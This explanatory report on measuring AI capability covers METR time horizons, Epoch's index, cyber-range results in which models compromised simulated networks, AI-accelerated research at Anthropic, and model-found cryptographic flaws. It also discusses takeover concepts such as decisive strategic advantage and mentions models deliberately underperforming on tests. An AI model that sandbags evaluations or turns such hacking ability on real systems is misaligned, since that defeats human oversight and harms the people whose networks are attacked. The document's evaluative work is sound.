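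Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve. If p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t hours, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a better model, and a higher β means its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is 0, so log₂(t) = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

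Suppose a model attempts thirty tasks once each, ten at each of three lengths. A computer searches for the values of α and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. Here those values are α = 1.39 and β = 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. The horizon is then 2², or four hours.

| Human time | Tasks solved | Best curve (4-hour horizon) | Same slope, 8-hour horizon |
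|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 of 10 | 80% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 5 of 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 16 hours | 2 of 10 | 20% | 33% |

The best curve also gives the 80% time horizon, which is one hour. But the results are only about four times as probable under this curve as under the one with an eight-hour horizon, which is too small a difference to rule out the second curve. Real estimates have the same problem. According to METR (2026), the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

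A horizon is an average over a mixed set of tasks, so a model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4 has a time horizon of about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) gives figures of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this prediction was much too low.

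The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model was solving most of the 228 tasks then in METR's suite, none of which was longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) had just raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, but there were still too few long tasks to measure later models precisely. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

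In the small example, suppose a better model solves eight of the ten 16-hour tasks, and its odds of success also halve each time task length doubles. Its odds at 16 hours are 4 to 1, so they fall to even at 64 hours, which is its horizon. If it solves one more of those ten tasks, the odds become 9 to 1 and the horizon becomes 144 hours. That one task adds 80 hours to the estimate, although nobody has tested the model on tasks longer than 16 hours. A model that solves every task has no finite horizon, just as a chess program that wins every game has no upper limit on its rating.

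Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models for abilities relevant to AI research. METR published a new version on 20 November 2026, with a title that describes these abilities as both improving fast and "harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can do doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

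METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is much more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that lengthens every task time by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than they should have been, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

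A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold rise in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the early 2026 version, found the same pace, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth had not slowed by November.

### When people can't supply the length

The time horizon has no human ceiling in principle. A machine could have a horizon of ten years, or of a thousand, which no individual could match. But measuring each point on the scale requires tasks of about that length and people to time on them, and both become scarce as the tasks get longer.

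If four people attempt a 40-hour task and all succeed, METR has to pay for 160 hours of skilled work to estimate how long that one task takes. Fifty such tasks would take about four years of one person's work. At the current pace, a 40-hour horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. To finish timing people on year-long tasks by then, anyone would have to start within eight months. Most work that takes a person a year involves colleagues, customers and changes of plan, so it is hard to turn into a self-contained task that a program can grade.

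METR therefore relies partly on expert estimates of task length. It used them for 29% of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite, because too few people had succeeded or the measurements weren't valid. Estimates are more common among the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models.

Some tasks cannot be rated by how long people need to complete them. Mathematicians have spent whole careers on the Riemann hypothesis without success, and nobody can say how many more they would need. On other tasks, such as guessing the next word of a text, extra hours hardly help people. ErnestScribbler notes that METR roughly estimates the time for tasks that no human tester completed. That is reasonable when four contractors failed a task that someone else could complete, but if nobody could complete it, any finite estimate is made up. The scale cannot measure an alien competence at such tasks,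 however valuable or dangerous that competence may be.

The average completion time excludes failed attempts, so a hard task that only the quickest people finish looks shorter than it should. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failures, time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR thinks another bias makes tasks look longer. Its testers start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would, and someone who already knew it would finish sooner.

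The time a task takes people can also be a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with task length, whereas METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. That assumption fitted the data well for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the machines. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold rises and look equally large on METR's chart.

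Nobody knows whether there are more such flat stretches, or steep ones, beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also cite work on other subjects, including video understanding, where the time a task took people hardly predicted whether a machine would succeed. Hours of human work are a useful unit in software because roughly the same tasks are hard for people and machines. If an AI had an alien profile of strengths, human hours could stop predicting its success in software too.

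### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and a program that marks the result, so a model with a horizon of a working week can't necessarily do a week of somebody's job. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

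Other comparisons with real work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons for 80% success, projected from another index, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's, though part of the gap may come from the projection. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

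These results matter for anyone who expects AI to replace staff, and they show that a human-level standard is still useful where machines fall below it. They are less reassuring about danger, because success at many harmful tasks can be checked automatically. A hacker, for example, knows at once whether a password works. For those tasks, a horizon measured on clean, checkable tasks may be the better guide.

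### An index with no human unit

METR's chart depends less on its human unit than it appears to. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI system an ability score in no particular unit. When they stretched these scores to fit METR's axis, the resulting chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart thus seems to track some general ability at software tasks, even in the range where minutes of human work are a weak measure of difficulty.

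Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index on a score of this kind. It combines 41 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one scale without converting anything into human terms. The method is item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which places models and benchmarks on the same line. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and s a number for how sharply the benchmark separates models, then

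expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores at once.

Models tested on more than one benchmark provide the links between them. In an example with three models and two benchmarks, s = 1 for both benchmarks, and the easy benchmark's difficulty is set at 0.

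| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New | not taken | 50% | 4 |

The old model's 50% on the easy benchmark puts it at 0, and the middle model's 88% puts it at 2. Since the middle model scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, that benchmark must lie 2 above it, at 4. The new model scores 50% there, so it is also at 4. The old and new models are therefore four units apart, although they took no test in common. On the easy benchmark alone, we would expect the new model to score 98% and an even better model 99%, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

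Human performance does not limit the index, which can keep rising after any single benchmark saturates, provided that someone keeps adding harder benchmarks and that enough models score in the middle range on both old and new ones. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164, GPT-5.6 Sol 162 and GPT-5 150.

A score of 166 on Epoch AI's index doesn't show whether a machine is better than people at anything. Epoch AI calls the score "an abstract number" on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores on particular benchmarks. Placing people on the same scale wouldn't work well, because some benchmarks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa. The index also depends on what test-makers chose to test, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it would give a very low score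 to a program that could only break into computer networks.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader complaint that no measure of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, a rise of one degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Without units like that, a measure can't show whether progress is speeding up or how much better a new model is. In the example above, the step from the old model to the middle one equals the next step only because of the formula used. Lewis is right about this, and METR's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates the problem. The order of the models is much more reliable than the distances between them. METR's horizons and Epoch's index both show progress speeding up from 2024, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely heavily on tasks that a program can mark.

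### A ladder through human level

In *The next Turing tests* (*Science*, August 2026), Hernández-Orallo, Collins and colleagues reject the idea, common to most of these scales, of a single ladder with human level as one rung and "superhuman" above it. They argue that although researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes talk of general intelligence and superintelligence. The Go program KataGo has no obvious place on such a ladder, because it outplays every professional but loses to a trick that an amateur would see. CHIA, a Cambridge centre where one of the article's authors works, summarises the article in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026).

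In place of the ladder, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose three standpoints for judging AI.

The first, diversity, concerns whether a system has the right mix of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. A hospital interpreter has to be accurate and say when it is unsure, but it doesn't need to play chess well. Partnership concerns whether a system makes the people who work with it more capable or leaves them dependent and out of practice. Measuring this requires studies over months or years, since a tool that improves a student's essays this term may weaken the student's writing by the next. Systemicity concerns the effects on everyone else, since an application can serve its user well and still do harm once millions of people use it.

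One can accept most of this objection and still keep a single scale. A model's Capabilities Index isn't enough reason to use it as an interpreter, but the index summarises more than the objection suggests, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Lee also gives separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra gets 170 and 164. If the units are comparable, these scores differ by six points, while the overall index has risen 16 points since GPT-5. On that assumption, more of the improvement is shared across tasks than specific to some of them, at least on the kinds of task that benchmarks cover.

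A scale tied to human performance also needn't treat human level as special. The time horizon takes its unit from people but continues past the point where a machine equals them. A single number also gives warning that a profile of separate scores may not. A government that sees horizons grow tenfold in a year knows it has little time, whereas with 40 scores, some rising and some flat, everyone can pick the ones that suit them.

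Diversity is the most useful of the three standpoints for judging danger, if evaluators also apply it to harmful roles. They would then ask whether a system's profile is good enough for hacking computer networks or forging evidence, and ignore its failures at other things. The other two standpoints, partnership and systemicity, would capture some effects of a strategic advantage. A system that made one company's hackers ten times as effective would do very well on partnership and very badly on systemicity. But evaluators would learn this from what the hackers had already done with the system, and could not tell from either result how much more it could do.

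## Measuring dangerous abilities directly

An evaluator can test whether an AI system is able to do something harmful by giving it the task in a safe place and seeing whether it succeeds. This is called a dangerous-capability test, and it doesn't require comparing the system with a person. The reasoning behind it goes back at least to 2014, when writers on AI risk began to define the systems that worried them by what those systems could do to the world.

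### Defining danger by its effects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. The holder could be a state, a company or an AI system. The advantage depends on what everyone else can do. A system that could read every encrypted message would give its owner enormous power if no one else had one, but much less if ten rival governments also had one and had changed their codes.

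Bostrom also lists six "cognitive superpowers", tasks that would give a system great power if it excelled at them. They are improving AI systems (including itself), long-range strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system that excelled at improving AI could use that ability to acquire the other five.

None of the six abilities requires a system to seem human. A program that could break into any network in the world but couldn't hold a conversation would do worse than ELIZA in a Turing test. Even social manipulation can work on people who know they are dealing with a machine, as the debate experiments with GPT-4 suggest.

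In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the broader idea of transformative AI, which he defined as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the definition to cover systems that lack many human abilities. For example, a system that could only design cheap machines for making almost any product might change the economy as much as steam power did, but it would fail a test in which a judge talks with it to see whether it seems human.

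Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) introduces the term prepotent AI. An AI system is prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, with an impact at least as great as humanity's own, and people could not stop it. A network of factories that built copies of themselves and slowly changed the atmosphere would qualify if nobody could shut it down, even if it understood no language.

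These definitions have no ceiling at human level, but they make poor tests. People recognise an industrial revolution only after it has begun, and nobody should run the experiment that would prove a system unstoppable. Evaluators therefore look for narrower abilities that could lead to such outcomes. In late 2026 they published striking results on three of them: hacking, AI research and cryptography.

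### Zero Energy

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest range, a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) attributes the incomplete twelfth run to an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

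The institute had tried to make Zero Energy hard. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute spent five months on the network, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had Britain's National Cyber Security Centre review the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy contained no weak path for the models to find, and it followed many of the best practices that companies use to defend themselves. No human helped the models during the attack. They did original investigation, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

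Other conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) therefore warns that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. The warning is fair as a statement about present risk, but the institute was right to switch the safeguards off when measuring ability, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation, since many real networks have people watching them.

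GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for hacking, the highest grade in its safety policy, and the institute said its results supported that rating.

### A ceiling set by the network

Eight months earlier, no model had completed even The Last Ones, the institute's range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives later results on the same range.

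| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

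Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said that his staff had expected Zero Energy to last "for a lot longer". The best models saturated it the first time the staff used it, so the results can't show which of the two Astra models is better at breaking in. The small number of runs adds to the uncertainty, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time.

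This ceiling doesn't depend on human ability, because a model gets full marks for compromising the network whether thousands of human hackers could have done the same or none could. The testers didn't need to be better hackers than the models either. They built the strongest network they could, and they could easily tell when a model had compromised it. But the institute hadn't planted a route through the network, so it had no guarantee that the network could be compromised. If every model had failed, nobody could have known whether the models were too weak or the defences were perfect.

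In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that tests near human level are likely to be useful only briefly. They point out that Go programs took about a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go may be an extreme case, since chess programs took decades to get from amateur to champion level, but the hacking results look more like Go than chess.

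The two models still differ in cost and time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, both more than two and a half times its successor's figures. The difference would matter to an attacker, because a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 of the successor's runs at about $168 each, more attempts than any human team could make by hand.

With active defenders, faster models would succeed more often than slower ones. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack that lasts 15.4 hours then escapes notice 45% of the time (0.95 raised to the power 15.4), and one that lasts 42.6 hours only 11% of the time. Two models that take these times and both score 100% on a network without defenders would get very different scores on a defended one. Those scores would also measure stealth and the ability to recover from a setback,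 which an unwatched network hardly tests.

Harder targets already exist. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, runs FrontierCyber, a suite in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on the suite.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
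| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but here it has plenty of room to improve. Both models did better on the "hard" challenges than on the "medium" ones. With so few models this may be chance, but it suggests that Irregular's labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these systems. A score of zero on the elite challenges, like GPT-5.6 Sol's zero on Zero Energy, doesn't show whether a model was close to succeeding.

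### Twice as fast, with the evidence removed

A model's ability to improve AI systems is harder to test than its ability to hack. Its contribution to research is spread over thousands of experiments, and a company may not know for months whether it helped. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, therefore looked at the pace of research across a whole company. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied unpublished data on the company's models, computing power and use of AI.

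METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

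Showing that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress, and Lewis complained that no AI measure provides one. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. We can therefore be more confident that progress has sped up than that its speed has doubled.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally are added, so most outsiders couldn't have seen it. Mowshowitz also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

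METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. But progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. These models are trained to work through problems at length, a method people can invent without help from AI.

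Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove unpublished information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. But readers have to take METR's conclusions on trust more than usual, and METR admits that it could lose access in future if it criticizes a company's redactions.

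The redactions also affect Anthropic's own account. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader of the public version would have thought the company was safely below the factor-of-two threshold.

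### Has a threshold been crossed?

The threshold mattered because Anthropic had tied its safety policy to it. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who had no part in METR's assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence, judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

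Cotra also reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the policy, the company can meet the threshold by expecting doubled progress, before it has observed any. This is a sensible trigger for precautions, because a company that waits for a year of data will have spent that year accelerating, but it is almost impossible for an outsider to verify what a company expects.

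METR's lower figure of 1.4, which covers models from all developers, would fall well short of a doubling. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models for benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR studied only Anthropic from the inside, so its report doesn't show whether other labs have accelerated as much.

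### Replacing a researcher or doubling the pace

An older kind of threshold is based on whether AI can replace a person. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, included one for a system that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The comparison with a human is clear, and anyone who has managed junior staff has some idea what the threshold means.

But AI can greatly speed up research before it can replace any researcher. Suppose it does 90% of a researcher's work in almost no time and can't do the other 10% at all. It fails the replacement test, yet the researcher now finishes ten projects in the time one used to take. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report in May for overlooking the chance of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

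Cotra's calculation shows how much help may be needed to double the pace of progress. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better methods, which get more out of each unit of computing power. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means going from two units to four. If computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods had contributed two thirds of the old progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

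Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, three times the output requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine, then raises it to perhaps ten because good ideas become harder to find as research progresses. Staff at Anthropic informally report a factor of about 12. This agreement provides only limited support for her estimate, because METR has found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up, and Cotra calls her own figure very uncertain.

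Even so, METR found that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's models therefore still fell short of the replacement standard in October, although they were at or near the threshold when judged by the rate of progress.

A lab could also pass the replacement threshold without speeding up research much. It would have passed the threshold if it gave every researcher one AI colleague of equal ability. But by Cotra's formula, doubling the labour would speed up the search for better methods by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4, if the computing power for experiments stayed the same.

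A rate of progress is closer to what people fear, since Bostrom's decisive advantage depends on how quickly a leader can pull away from its rivals. It also remains useful after AI outperforms every researcher, when AI would easily pass a replacement test. But measuring a rate requires a baseline, months of data and a judgement about causes. The rate also describes a company as a whole, so evaluators can't use it to identify which model made the difference. They can at least run a replacement test on a model before anyone puts it to work.

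### Weaknesses that nobody had reported

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the flaws no immediate threat to the public, and say that the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attack even by quantum computers, do not share them.

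This result can't be placed on any scale tied to human performance, because there are no human completion times to compare it with. It can only be compared with what people had already published about these methods. Spy agencies don't publish their findings, so someone may already have known it in secret.

It isn't clear how much credit belongs to the models and how much to the researchers testing them. But two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which makes luck a less likely explanation. It also means other developers may soon be able to do the same.

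Cryptography has its own scale of difficulty. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. AES scrambles data in a series of rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds because the full cipher is too strong. They can make the problem harder by adding one round at a time.

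They can also count the operations that an attack needs. Human Progress' *AI model finds new flaws in weakened encryption* reports that the AES attack was 200 to 1,000 times faster than the best from human research. Cryptographers usually write such numbers as powers of two, and a speedup of that size lowers the exponent by about 8 to 10. An attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ operations would then need roughly 2⁹⁰, which is still far beyond any computer. Claude's contribution therefore beat the human record but was harmless in practice, though an equal improvement to an attack that was already almost feasible could expose real secrets.

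Some of these findings are easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. A modest speed-up like the one for AES is harder to confirm, since nobody can run the attack to the end. A machine-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem is the one they meant to prove.

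The public can't place the December findings on the scale because it has neither code nor proof. US agencies' descriptions of the findings were hard to reconcile. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the National Security Agency wrote on 2 December of "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while three federal bodies said in a joint notice the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

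The secrecy is hard to criticise, because publishing the methods would give them to attackers. For now, two companies and some officials have a strategic advantage because they know where part of the world's encryption fails, though this knowledge becomes less useful as others replace the weak methods. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own replacement forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Outsiders would have to ask the people who hold the advantage how large it is.

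### Who has to change, and how fast

Showing that an AI has an ability in a laboratory is different from showing that it has affected the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that advanced AI will be transformative, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of its effects more than progress in capabilities will. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome all such obstacles and people who don't take AI's potential seriously. Two of them made a similar case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

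If they are right, a rising score on a dangerous-capability test predicts harm poorly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also doubts that it carries over to messier work. A laboratory that discovers drugs twice as fast still has to wait for clinical trials, and a hospital may take years to adopt the resulting drugs.

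Their argument is strongest for uses that need many people to cooperate, which account for most of the economic benefits, and weaker for attacks. An intruder with $168 doesn't have to retrain a workforce or persuade a regulator, and slow institutions make the intruder's work easier. In cryptography, for example, the flaws exist now, but every organisation that relies on the affected methods has to replace them, and even the two companies that know exactly what is wrong need until some time in 2027 to finish.

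Kapoor and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. Their position implies that evaluators could also measure how long defenders take to notice an intruder, repair a flaw or replace an old cipher, and compare those times with how fast AI systems attack. If a model breaks in within 15 hours and a company takes three weeks to install a security update, the gap is a better measure of the danger than the model's score alone.

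The argument that AI's effects will be slow is also least certain for AI research. A lab can start using a better model within days to help develop the next one, since the work happens in one organization with staff who are eager to use it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. Limited computing power for experiments could still slow it.

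### Dangers that nobody thought to test

A direct test can reveal a danger only if someone has thought of it. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses because they test their models' skill at cryptography. If they had tested only for hacking into networks, they might have released models with an ability that nobody knew about. A surprising trait can go unnoticed for a long time even when thousands of people use a system every day, as KataGo's blind spot did.

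Testers can reduce the problem by setting a goal and leaving the method open. On Zero Energy, the models found ways in that the designers hadn't put there and didn't know about. But the institute still had to choose networks as the target. Bostrom's list helps somewhat with that choice, though evaluators have made uneven progress on the abilities it names. They can watch a model break into a network in an afternoon, but skill at long-range strategy may take years to show, and no short test can reliably replace that long observation.

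Success on these tests is stronger evidence than failure. A model that compromises a network can evidently do so under those conditions, but a model might fail because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions, and later users may do better. A model may also underperform on purpose.

General measures such as Epoch's index can't identify a particular danger, but they can help developers decide when to look for new ones. A model that scores well above its predecessors on many unrelated benchmarks has probably also improved in ways nobody has measured, so its developer has reason to test for more dangers before release. Several of the most worrying abilities of 2026 appeared in unreleased models, which only the developers and the few evaluators they gave access could test.
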